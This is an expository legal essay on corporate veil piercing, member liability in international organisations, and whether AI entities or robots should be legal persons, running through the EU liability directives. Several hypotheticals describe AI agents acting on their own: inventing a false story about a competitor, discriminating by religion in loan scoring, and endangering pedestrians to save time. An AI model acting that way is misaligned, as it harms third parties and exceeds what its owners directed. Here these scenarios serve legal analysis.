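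The case against wider liability is strongest for large organizations. A small state might hesitate to join if it could have to pay all the damages for a decision it had opposed. Members that feared liability would also want closer control over daily operations, but many organizations need some independence to do their work. Lenders can protect themselves by asking members for guarantees, but involuntary creditors, such as a person injured by the organization's peacekeepers, can't.

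In 1991, the scholar C. F. Amerasinghe proposed a compromise that the International Law Commission cites in support of its reliance rule. Members would be presumed not to be liable, but creditors could overcome that presumption by showing that members had given them reason to expect payment. This protects people who relied on the members, but not those who had never heard of the organization before it injured them.

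### Questions for the creator of an AI entity

The Articles do not bind private developers, and the Commission left out even private bodies that are members of an international organization. Applying its rules to an AI entity is therefore only an analogy, like the comparison between robots and the Tin Council that three scholars drew in 2017. The analogy is still useful because it raises specific questions about the person who created the entity.

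By analogy with Article 58, a developer would be liable for an AI entity's wrongful act if it helped the entity commit the act and knew the circumstances. A developer that gives the entity stolen passwords, knowing that it will use them to empty bank accounts, would be liable, but one that carelessly releases a system with poor safeguards would not, because the test requires knowledge. Ordinary negligence law can hold the careless developer liable, so victims would be worse off than they are now if a legislature copied Article 58 and made it the only basis for holding developers liable.

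Article 59 requires that the creator directed and controlled the harmful act and knew the circumstances. An owner who orders an AI entity to publish a false story about a competitor has directed and controlled the act. The case is harder if the owner tells the entity to win customers by whatever method it chooses and the entity invents the story, because the owner may have known nothing about it. Owners will meet this test less often as AI agents gain more freedom.

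The exception for members that act within the organization's rules makes sense when a state has one vote among many, but it would also need rethinking for a company with one owner and one AI agent. The owner may be able to write the rules and could then give orders that comply with them. The Commission's view that the size of the membership matters in borderline cases counts against extending the exception to such an owner.

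Coercion fits AI systems least naturally, since it is unclear what it would mean to threaten one. A more practical test is whether the creator left the entity no lawful way to carry out its instructions. If the creator can rewrite those instructions, coercion is hard to distinguish from direction and control.

The most useful question, drawn from Article 61, is whether the creator used the entity to do what the creator could not lawfully do itself. Suppose the law forbids banks to consider applicants' religion, and a bank sets up an AI entity to which the ban does not apply. The entity scores applicants partly by religion, and the bank lends according to the scores. By the logic of Article 61, the bank would be responsible even if the entity had broken no law.

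But this would not cover every liability shield. A creator that gives a delivery-robot entity very little money has not evaded any obligation unless the law required it to provide more or buy insurance. Intent could also be difficult to prove when the creator has an ordinary business reason for using a separate entity.

Under Article 62, the creator's liability would depend on whether it promised to pay or led people to expect that it would. A customer might reasonably expect a developer to stand behind an AI entity that trades under the developer's name and advertises its backing, but a pedestrian knocked down by the entity's robot would not have relied on any such expectation. To protect the pedestrian, a legislature could require the creator to sign a promise to compensate anyone the entity injures before it can register the entity. The creator would have to make this promise to the victims,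 because a promise to fund the entity would leave them without a direct claim against the creator, just as the tin creditors had none against the member states.

If the Commission's approach in Article 40 were applied to an AI entity, its creator would have to put more money into it after an accident only if the entity's own rules required it, and a creator who writes those rules can leave that requirement out. A statute would have to impose the duty, as Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies tries to do. For dangerous activities, Belarus's suggestion would go further and make the creator liable to the victim for whatever the entity could not pay.

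## Veil piercing: when courts make owners pay a company's debts

In both American and English law, the default rule is that a company's debts are its own, even if one person owns and controls it. If no statute makes the owner of an AI entity pay its debts, and the owner has not promised to, a victim can still ask a court to pierce the veil and make the owner pay. American courts do this to ordinary companies fairly often, but English courts hardly ever do.

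In the leading case, a London bootmaker named Aron Salomon sold his business in 1892 to a new company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. His wife and five of their children held one share each, because the law required seven members. The company paid him partly in debentures, secured debts that ranked ahead of ordinary creditors' claims. It soon failed, and the ordinary creditors got nothing.

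The lower courts made Salomon responsible for the shortfall, but the House of Lords reversed them in *Salomon v A. Salomon and Company, Limited* (1897). It held that a trader could sell his business to a company like this one even to limit his liability and be paid before other creditors. Lord Herschell could not see why a creditor should care whether seven people owned the capital or one.

The rule can also hurt owners. In 1925 the House of Lords decided that the sole owner of a timber company could not claim on insurance he had taken out in his own name, because the timber that burned belonged to the company.

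### A taxi fleet in ten companies

In 1962 a New York taxi ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. He sued the driver, the Seon Cab Corporation, which owned the taxi, and William Carlton, who he said was a shareholder in Seon and nine other taxi companies. Each company had two cabs, and each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required. Walkovszky alleged that the ten companies shared finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and that the owners had split up a single business to defraud the public.

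In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals voted 5–2 to dismiss the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky amend his complaint and try again. No court had heard evidence yet, so the only issue was whether his allegations, if true, would make Carlton liable.

Judge Fuld, writing for the majority, separated two arguments that the complaint had combined. If the ten companies were parts of one business, Walkovszky could collect from the nine sister companies as well as from Seon. But Carlton himself would be liable only if he was running the taxis as his own private business and the companies were dummies. He might have been doing that if, for example, he moved personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Walkovszky had alleged that Carlton organized, managed and dominated the companies, but Fuld did not think that was enough.

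Fuld also held that Seon's few assets and little insurance were not enough to make Carlton pay. Otherwise, thousands of New York drivers who owned a single cab through a company and carried the same minimum cover would have become personally liable too. Fuld agreed with the trial judge that if the minimum was too low, "the remedy lies not with the courts but with the Legislature."

Judge Keating dissented. He thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income, knowing that a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to injure people. The cabs seemed to be mortgaged, and creditors could not seize the valuable medallions that licensed them. Keating thought the legislature had set the low insurance minimum so that victims would get something from owners who could not afford more coverage, not to protect owners whose profits would have paid for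 better insurance.

Keating's proposed rule was fairly narrow. It made shareholders liable if they took part in running a company that served the public and the company's capital was too small for liabilities certain to arise in the ordinary course of business. It spared owners whose companies could not afford extra insurance, or had started with enough money and lost it. This answers Fuld's worry about the single-cab drivers well, although judges would have had to decide how much capital each kind of business needs.

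Keating drew on *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool leased it and never had substantial assets. Justice Traynor reasoned that owners can be personally liable if they provide too little capital and actively take part in the company's affairs.

Lawyers usually cite only the 1966 decision, but Walkovszky then amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet in their individual capacities. The New York Appellate Division's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968) let the claim proceed, though one judge objected that the new allegations were too vague. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, agreed in *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968) and added that Walkovszky would have to prove his allegations at trial.

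### The American tests

Most American states use some version of a two-part test. The claimant must show that the owner dominated the company so thoroughly that the two were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would lead to fraud or serious injustice. Judges describe such a company as the owner's "alter ego" or "instrumentality". Under the instrumentality version, the claimant must also show that the owner's misuse of the company caused the loss.

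To decide whether a company was really separate from its owner, judges look at how the owner ran it. They are more likely to hold owners liable who mixed personal and company money, took funds out at will, or neglected board meetings and records. They also consider whether the company shared offices and staff with the owner's other businesses, and whether it had enough capital for the risks it took. Judges have no agreed list of factors or way of weighing them. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, mentions a 31-point checklist and quotes Benjamin Cardozo's 1926 complaint that the subject was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor".

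Thin capitalization means giving a company too little money for the liabilities it is likely to incur. Most courts count it against the owner but will not pierce the veil on that ground alone. California courts, which decided *Minton*, have been more receptive to the argument. Thompson suggests that the state's long history of making shareholders pay part of a corporation's debts may have encouraged its courts to pierce.

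Piercing the veil is harder in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Only the state's Court of Chancery can do it. The court considers the usual factors, including capital and solvency, but also requires fraud or injustice in how the owner used the company itself. An unpaid judgment does not count as such an injustice, since almost everyone who asks a court to pierce the veil has an unpaid claim. In *Wallace v. Wood* (1999), the court said the company must be a sham that exists only as a vehicle for fraud.

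The Court of Chancery has sometimes been less strict. In *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021), it allowed a piercing claim to proceed against a parent company that had allegedly diverted money from a subsidiary to avoid paying a judgment. In Delaware, a piercing claim is much stronger if the owners took money out of the company to avoid paying a creditor than if they only put little money in.

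Texas makes veil piercing even harder in contract cases. A 1989 statute requires a contract creditor to show that the shareholder used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for the shareholder's direct personal benefit. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas' Statutory Standard* describes how a judge applied the Texas rules to a $29 million deal that the buyer never funded. The judge dismissed the piercing claim but let a separate fraud claim continue.

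These differences matter because owners choose where to incorporate. American courts often apply the law of the state of incorporation when they decide whether shareholders owe a company's debts. Some courts apply their own state's law instead, especially to protect local victims, so the owners of a Delaware company that injures someone in California cannot be sure that Delaware's rules will apply.

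### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson collected 1,583 American decisions reported up to 1985 and found that courts pierced the veil in 40% of them. The rate was almost 50% for companies with a single shareholder and 35% for those with more than three shareholders but no public market in their shares. Only nine cases involved publicly traded companies, and courts did not pierce the veil in any of them.

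One might expect judges to be kinder to accident victims than to lenders and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company. Thompson found the opposite, with courts piercing in 42% of contract cases and 31% of tort cases. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, that does not depend on a contract.)

Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, studied a larger set of 2,908 cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 48.5% of them. Oh treated fraud as a separate category because the same deception can appear in court as either a contract claim or a tort claim. Fraud claims succeeded most often, and tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) reports that Oh also redid the comparison of tort and contract claims for the periods covered by earlier studies, and found rates of 53% in tort and 46% in contract.

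Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen examined 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 and found that courts pierced the veil in 35.4% of them. Adding the samples from two earlier studies gave them 662 cases from about thirty years. Courts pierced in 32.5% of these cases overall, in 31.2% of contract cases and in 21.0% of tort cases. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen followed Thompson in not treating fraud as a separate type of claim, which may explain part of the disagreement with Oh. Their tort figures also come from few cases, since only 32 of their own cases were tort claims, and courts pierced in five of those.

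In the combined sample, courts pierced in 88% of the cases where they found that a company was undercapitalized. This doesn't show that thin funding leaves owners almost unprotected, because judges made that finding in only 15% of the cases, and a judge who has decided to pierce has every reason to mention anything that supports the decision. Thompson also found that undercapitalization made more difference in contract cases than in tort cases.

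The newest study, *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025), examined more than 300 successful claims decided over almost four years. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners deceived creditors or improperly took money out of the company. The study gives no success rate because it covers only successful claims, but it suggests that honest owners who put little money into a company but leave its earnings there have less to fear than owners who lie or strip its assets.

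These percentages don't measure a new claimant's chance of winning, because most disputes settle and many decisions go unreported. Thompson points out that defendants who expect to lose over thin capital have more reason to settle, which removes some of the strongest claims from the count. Tort figures may also be skewed. *Bankruptcy Veil-Piercing* considers the possibility that accident victims use easier legal theories where they can, which would leave a larger share of hard cases among those that rely on piercing.

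A study's results also depend on which decisions it counts. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen counted dismissals of piercing claims as refusals to pierce, but left out decisions that let a claim go forward. Their method would count Walkovszky's 1966 defeat as a refusal but exclude his 1968 success.

### England: concealment and evasion

Cape Industries was an English company whose group mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through subsidiaries (companies it controlled). American workers who fell ill won a judgment against Cape in Texas, where it had not defended the case, and asked the English courts to enforce the judgment. They had to show that Cape itself had been present in America. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal decided that it had not.

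The workers argued that Cape ran the group as a single economic unit, but the court would not ignore a subsidiary's separate legal personality for that reason, or because justice seemed to require it. Cape had reorganized its American business so that any future liability there would fall on other companies. The court considered this a legitimate use of company law, whether or not it was desirable.

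The divorce of Michael and Yasmin Prest led to a further narrowing of English law on veil piercing. Michael Prest owned and controlled a group of oil companies and spent their cash as he pleased. The trial judge called the group his "money box" and ordered him to pay Yasmin Prest £17.5 million, partly by having two of the companies transfer seven properties to her. The companies objected that the properties belonged to them.

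In the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption tried to clarify the case law by distinguishing concealment from evasion. In concealment, someone uses a company to hide who is really acting. A court can look behind the company to find the facts and apply ordinary law to them without piercing the veil. One of Lord Sumption's examples was a director who had a secret profit paid to an offshore company. He said the director would have been just as liable if the money had gone to the director's uncle.

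Evasion occurs when a person who already has a legal obligation uses a company to avoid it. Mr Horne, a former managing director, had promised not to compete with his old employer but then set up a company to run a competing business. The court ordered both Horne and the company to stop. Mr Lipman agreed to sell a property, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled. The court ordered both Lipman and the company to complete the sale.

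Lord Sumption would allow piercing only for evasion, and only to remove the advantage gained from the company's separateness. He did not consider it an abuse to arrange for a company to incur a liability in the first place, because "that is what incorporation is all about". He thought the same of liabilities that do not come from contracts, so accident victims would get no special treatment.

Prest's companies had acquired the properties long before the marriage broke down, and nothing suggested that he had been trying to avoid an obligation to his wife, so the court did not pierce the veil. Yasmin Prest won the properties anyway, because the court concluded that the companies held them on trust for her husband. Some of the other judges doubted that every case would fit into one of the two categories. But a claimant in England now has little hope of piercing the veil unless the owner's obligation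 existed before the company became involved.

### A parent company's own duty

A claimant does not need to pierce the veil if the parent company, which owns or controls the subsidiary, broke a duty of its own. The US Supreme Court explained the difference between veil piercing and this direct liability in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. Under a federal statute, whoever operated the plant could be made to pay for the clean-up. The government wanted money from the parent of the company that had run it.

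The court held that ordinary oversight of a subsidiary does not make the parent an operator. The parent must have run the plant itself, particularly the work that involved pollution. People who are officers of both companies usually count as acting for the subsidiary when they deal with its business. But one of the parent's environmental managers had played a large part in the plant's pollution problems without holding any position at the subsidiary, so the court sent the case back for further findings about that manager's role.

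David Chandler, another victim of Cape's asbestos, succeeded through the English version of this route. He had worked for a Cape subsidiary from 1959 to 1962 and learned decades later that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed and no insurance covered his claim. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held the parent liable for its own negligence.

The two companies were in the same business, and the parent knew more about the dangers of asbestos. It also knew, or should have known, that the subsidiary's factory was unsafe and that workers would rely on the parent to use its knowledge to protect them. Lady Justice Arden emphasized that she was not piercing the veil. Cape had won in 1990 because its subsidiaries' presence in America was not its own, but that argument did not help it against a claim about its own failure to act.

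The UK Supreme Court extended this reasoning beyond employees. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British mining group over pollution from a subsidiary's copper mine. The court said the parent's duty depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the operations that caused the harm. Ownership alone was not enough. A parent might also owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it did not.

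*Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills in the Niger Delta. The court warned against putting too much weight on the mere fact that a parent controls its subsidiary, since the parent can still leave the relevant activity entirely to the subsidiary's managers. The court focused instead on how far the parent actually took part in managing that activity, which the claimants might prove from internal documents.

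Both rulings decided only whether the claims could go ahead in England, not whether the parent was liable. Awkwardly, the approach also exposes a parent that gets involved in safety to more legal risk than one that stays away.

### The case for unlimited liability in tort

In a 1991 article, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a much simpler rule. If a company could not pay its tort victims in full, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their holdings. Victims would not have to prove fraud, control or carelessness by any shareholder. Shareholders would still have limited liability to creditors who deal with the company by contract.

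The rule would address the judgment-proof problem, because shareholders would have to cover harm the company could not pay for. Proportional liability would also meet much of the usual objection about capital markets. Investors would need to know how rich the other shareholders were if any shareholder might have to pay the whole debt, but this matters far less if someone with 1% of the shares owes at most 1% of the shortfall.

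California used a similar rule for all corporate debts until 1931. Mark Weinstein (2003) found no evidence that the change to limited liability affected share prices. This weakens the claim that proportional liability would wreck the stock market, although modern tort claims can be far larger than most of the liabilities those shareholders faced.

Critics doubted that victims could collect from shareholders. Janet Cooper Alexander (1992) argued that a state court would often lack jurisdiction over shareholders scattered across the country, and that the proposal would probably require federal legislation. Joseph Grundfest (1992) expected shares in risky companies to move to people whom American courts could not easily reach, while other investors would use financial contracts to get similar returns without owning the shares.

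These objections are serious for a company with a million shareholders. They are much weaker when the company has a single owner whom the victim can identify and sue, though that owner could put another thinly funded company in between. A legislature could adopt the rule for companies with one or a few owners and exempt publicly traded ones.

### Ten AI agents in ten companies

Suppose a developer builds ten AI agents that run delivery businesses. The developer puts each agent in a separate company with $50,000 and no liability insurance, and owns all the shares. To save time, one agent sends its robot along a crowded pavement, and the robot knocks down a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins $2 million in damages against that agent's company but can collect only $50,000.

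In New York, the pedestrian could argue, as Walkovszky did, that the ten companies were one business. Shared bank accounts would support this, as would agents lending one another robots without charge. But the argument would bring in only the other nine companies' money, for a total of $500,000, a quarter of the award.

Holding the developer liable would take more, but an older taxi case that Fuld discussed shows how a court could do it. In *Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*, the defendant owned no shares in the companies that ran the taxis, though mostly the same people owned both. Its name was on the cabs, and it serviced, inspected, repaired and dispatched them, which was enough to make it liable. A developer that puts its name on the robots, maintains them, runs the agents on its own servers and assigns their deliveries would closely resemble Terminal. The developer's own shareholders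 would be in Carlton's position and much harder to hold liable.

It helped Carlton that New York's legislature had set the minimum insurance for taxis and that his companies apparently carried it. If no law sets a minimum for AI agents, the developer cannot claim to have met one, though a court might still say that setting one is the legislature's job. Even Keating's more generous rule might not help the pedestrian, because it applied to liabilities that were certain to arise. New AI agents may have no accident record, so the best evidence of that certainty would be the developer's own tests and incident reports.

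If the companies were formed in Delaware and its law applied, an accident and an empty bank account would not be enough to pierce the veil. The pedestrian would have a stronger case with proof that the developer emptied each company's account every night. Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies has its own limit on piercing. In England the claim would almost certainly fail, because the developer owed the pedestrian nothing when it set up the companies. The outcome would be different if a court had ordered the developer to stop copying a competitor's database, and the developer had then created an eleventh company whose agent kept copying it.

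The agents' autonomy complicates the question of control, which can mean control of the company or of the harmful act. The pedestrian can prove control of the company with ordinary evidence, such as who owns the shares, who can withdraw money and who can replace the agent. Control of the harmful act is harder to prove, because the developer never told the agent to use the pavement and may not have known about it until after the accident.

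American piercing tests focus mostly on control of the company, so an unexpected decision by the agent should not defeat the claim. But the developer would have a new argument that the company was independent. Walkovszky alleged that Carlton's companies had no separate existence, whereas this company has a manager that chooses customers, suppliers and routes itself. An AI agent can also keep flawless accounts and board records at almost no cost, so the claimant might not find the sloppy formalities that have helped many others.

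The pedestrian should therefore ask for the agent's instructions and for logs of every time the developer changed or overrode them. An instruction to put the developer's profits ahead of the company's interests would be damaging, because under the majority's reasoning in *Walkovszky*, an owner is liable for using control of a company to further the owner's business instead of the company's. The power to switch off the agent is much weaker evidence by itself, because any sole shareholder can close a company. The use of the same model for all ten agents is also weak evidence, since unrelated businesses might use it too.

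A direct claim against the developer is probably the pedestrian's best chance. The developer is likely to know more about the agent's weaknesses than anyone else, and the company that owns the robot may have no human staff. If the developer monitors the robots and sends safety updates, it is taking part in the activity that caused the harm, which is what mattered in *Vedanta*. A developer might be tempted to stop monitoring for that reason, but it could still be liable for careless design or for releasing the agent without proper testing.

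If the developer was careful throughout, a negligence claim against it fails, and the pedestrian may recover only the $50,000. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, the developer would owe the remaining $1.95 million because it was the company's only shareholder, and nobody would have to prove who controlled the agent.

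## The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making some robots legal persons. A robot with that status would itself owe compensation for any damage it caused. The idea was the last of six options in paragraph 59 of the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), and it drew far more attention than the other five.

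The resolution only asked the Commission to study the options when assessing a future law. It was not itself a law, and the Parliament cannot propose legislation. The sixth option was to eventually create a special legal status for at least the most advanced robots, which would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament did not explain who would represent such a robot in court or where its money would come from.

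Most of the other options dealt with paying for damage, and none of these required robots to be legal persons. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do, and a compensation fund could pay when no insurance covered the damage. Each robot could have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage.

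The third option contained the most obvious liability shield. It would have limited the liability of a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a compensation fund or jointly bought insurance. This would protect the people behind a robot without making the robot a legal person. In another paragraph, the Parliament insisted that, except for property damage, the law should not restrict compensation just because a non-human agent caused the harm. The two passages seem to allow a cap on compensation for property damage but not for injuries, though the third option does not make that distinction.

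### The gap in liability

The Parliament thought existing law worked well enough when a victim could trace a robot's behaviour to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience might do something that nobody foresaw. For example, a delivery robot might learn that crossing a school car park saves time, and then hit a child there. The Parliament feared that if the programmer and the owner had been careful, the traditional rules would not identify anyone who had to pay. It had a similar worry about machines that choose their own trading partners and negotiate contracts.

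The gap is real for negligence claims, but the Parliament overstated it. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a dangerous design can count as a defect. The resolution describes the directive as covering only manufacturing defects. A defect may still be very hard to prove. But a legislature does not need to create a new kind of person to deal with harm that involved no carelessness, because it can make the owner or manufacturer liable without fault.

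The Parliament was less sure that existing liability rules left a gap than its critics sometimes suggest. An earlier draft stated that robots' autonomy made the ordinary rules insufficient, but the final version only raises the question of whether they are sufficient. The Parliament also said that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It suggested that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the robot's autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with making the most autonomous robots themselves responsible.

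### The case against

The fullest criticism came later in 2017 from the three scholars, a computer scientist and two lawyers, who compared robots with the International Tin Council. They started from the premise that legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties, which a legislature can grant separately. In 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was a legal person and could bring claims against states, but did not have all the rights and duties of a state. On this view, a legislature should ask whether giving robots a particular right or duty would serve the purposes of the legal system, rather than whether robots should be persons in general.

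A right or duty can also exist in law but have no effect in practice. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and these have some effect because anyone in the country can sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 Ecuadorians sued successfully to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties likewise need a procedure for enforcing them. The United Nations can bring claims, but the people it injures have no reliable way to sue it.

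The scholars thought the law should mainly serve those it already recognizes as persons, and should favor human beings when equally weighty moral rights conflict. They accepted that a robot with moral rights might have some claim to legal personality, but they doubted that existing robots had such rights and saw no obligation to build robots that did. The decision therefore depended on practical benefits and drawbacks.

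One drawback was that people would use robots as liability shields. If a robot alone had to pay for its mistakes, its creators would have good reason to give it the work most likely to end in a lawsuit. Courts can pierce the veil of an ordinary company, but judges faced with a new type of entity may find no rule that lets them do so. The scholars thought this had happened to the tin creditors.

They also worried about robots that no person controls. Courts pierce the veil to reach a person who is using the entity, but an autonomous robot might receive no instructions after its release. Someone would still have to represent it in court, and it would need money to pay a judgment. The law could require its creator to fund an account at the start, but the robot might spend the money. Courts have other ways to deal with a human who cannot pay, including prison, but these would have little effect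 on a robot.

The scholars conceded that very careful planning might solve some of these problems. But they concluded that electronic personality was morally unnecessary and legally troublesome, and that purely artificial entities should never become legal persons.

Their argument works well against a bare grant of personality, which is roughly what the Parliament had floated, but it does not justify never granting robots personality. If personality is divisible, a legislature can let a robot hold insurance and be sued while leaving its manufacturer fully liable. A statute on electronic persons could also provide the kind of rule the tin creditors lacked. Even a robot that receives no orders has a manufacturer, and usually someone who profits from it. The statute could make either liable without proof of control.

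In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, also found the supposed gaps overstated. He pointed out that personality would take responsibility away from people who already bear it and encourage them to shift their risks to electronic persons. Companies create the same incentive, but lawmakers accept it because limited liability encourages investment. Chesterman thought the law could develop a form of veil piercing for AI. But if a human can manipulate an AI system to avoid liability, that may suggest the system does not deserve separate personality.

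### The case for

The idea was much older than the Parliament's resolution. In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked, as a thought experiment about future systems, whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that trustees who break their duties must compensate the beneficiaries, and an AI would have no money to do so. Solum answered that it could be insured, and insurance has been part of the case for AI personality ever since.

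Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, later proposed partial legal capacity, which would give a software agent only the legal capacities its job requires. An agent that buys supplies for a restaurant could make contracts that bind the restaurant, but could not own anything. If the agent's wrongful decision injured someone, the restaurant would be liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. English law does not currently impose this kind of liability because AI systems are not legal persons. Teubner's proposal is close to the opposite of a liability shield, since it would give the agent legal status partly so that its user has to pay for the harm it causes.

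*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, who compare AI systems with Roman slaves trading through a *peculium*, a fund that the master let the slave manage. Creditors could generally sue the master only up to the fund's value. An AI system's owner could set aside a similar fund. That might suit a supplier who can ask how much the fund contains before dealing with the system, but it would do little for a pedestrian whose injuries cost more than the fund holds.

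Supporters of electronic personality also argued that it would let someone injured by a robot sue the robot itself, without having to work out whether the programmer, the owner or the maintenance company was at fault. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, reported that advocates wanted compulsory insurance, which the robot's own earnings could fund. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, thought that making manufacturers or owners liable would no longer work once robots were fully autonomous.

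It would be easier to recover damages from a well-insured robot that was liable without fault than from a string of companies blaming one another, but mostly because of the insurance and the strict liability. Victims of car accidents in the EU can already claim directly against the insurer, even though the car is not a legal person.

Legal personality could add some protection if the robot owned its own fund. Entity shielding would stop the manufacturer's creditors from taking the fund if the manufacturer went bankrupt, although a trust could do much the same. Victims would gain from this only if they kept their claims against the people behind the robot, and they could easily end up worse off if a claim against the robot replaced those claims.

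### How the EU dropped the idea

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries published an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personality. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a legal scholar who signed the letter, names the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans as the letter's author and counts 257 signatories by June. It also describes a seminar in Utrecht where Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create such a status.

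*Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes the letter's description of the proposal as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". According to longer extracts in Gizmodo, the signatories thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for robots' actions. They argued that a robot could not be a person in the way humans are, because it would then have human rights such as dignity and citizenship. They also argued that it could not be a person in the way companies are, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

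These arguments were not the strongest available, because a legislature can create a legal person without giving it dignity or citizenship, and can require a robot to have a human representative. Nevejans came closer to identifying the real danger when she told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert who also signed the letter, called the proposal a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility.

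Paragraph 59 did not specify whether manufacturers would remain liable once robots became persons. Limited liability was on the same list, so the critics had reason to be suspicious. Mady Delvaux, the member of the Parliament who led the work on the resolution, told Delcker that she mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that the Parliament might yet decide the idea was a bad one.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that the Commission had set up to advise it, made a better argument. Its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group thought that people or existing legal persons could generally answer for the harm these systems cause. Where they could not, it preferred new laws aimed at people to creating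 a new category of person.

The experts asked what would happen if a self-driving car, rather than its operator, were liable for accidents. Somebody would have to give the car assets or pay for its insurance. If that money did not fully compensate victims, personality would cap liability, and victims would try to collect from whoever benefited from the car, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the money matched what victims could recover under existing law, the car's personality would be a formality. This argument is hard to rebut, except that it leaves out the protection a separate fund might give victims if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

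The experts recommended strict liability for operators of certain risky technologies instead of legal personality for AI. An operator is someone who benefits from the technology and controls its risk. In one example, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves a factory because its sensors malfunction, and it runs into a passer-by. Under the experts' recommendation, the factory should pay even if nobody there was careless.

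A self-driving car may have two operators, because its owner decides where it goes while a company supplies the maps and software updates. The experts proposed strict liability for whichever operator has more control over the risk. They also wanted a business that uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper to be liable for the system as it would be for the human. This second rule would achieve much of what Teubner wanted without giving the system any legal capacity.

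The Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it passed the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. If a victim could not trace the harm to a particular decision, the law could still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

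The draft law attached to the resolution would have made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. It would have presumed that other operators were at fault. If a system had several operators, the victim could have collected full compensation from any one of them. The Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons, but it still wanted to limit what the people behind an AI system would owe. It wanted to cap compensation well below the ceiling in the Product Liability Directive. A victim whose losses exceeded the cap would have needed another claim, for instance against the manufacturer, to recover the rest.

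### Two directives on liability

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, neither of which would have made AI a legal person. Under the first, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. If a clinic had ignored the instructions for its diagnostic software and the software had missed a patient's cancer, the patient would still have had to show that the clinic was at fault, but might not have had to explain how its mistake affected the software's output.

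The proposal was more modest than the strict liability the Parliament had asked for, but in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). In May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025.

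The other proposal was a new Product Liability Directive. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* dates its adoption to October 2024. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a device or delivered over the internet. The company that develops the software, including an AI system, is liable as its manufacturer. If another company builds a defective AI system into its own product, a victim can claim against both. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

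Victims have to prove their damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from an update or from learning that the manufacturer still controls.

This closes much of the gap that worried the Parliament in 2017, but not all of it. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury, property damage and lost data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover an airfare. It also excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Victims who want to sue a business that used an AI system but did not manufacture it must rely mainly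 on national law. The withdrawn directive would have helped them most in those cases.

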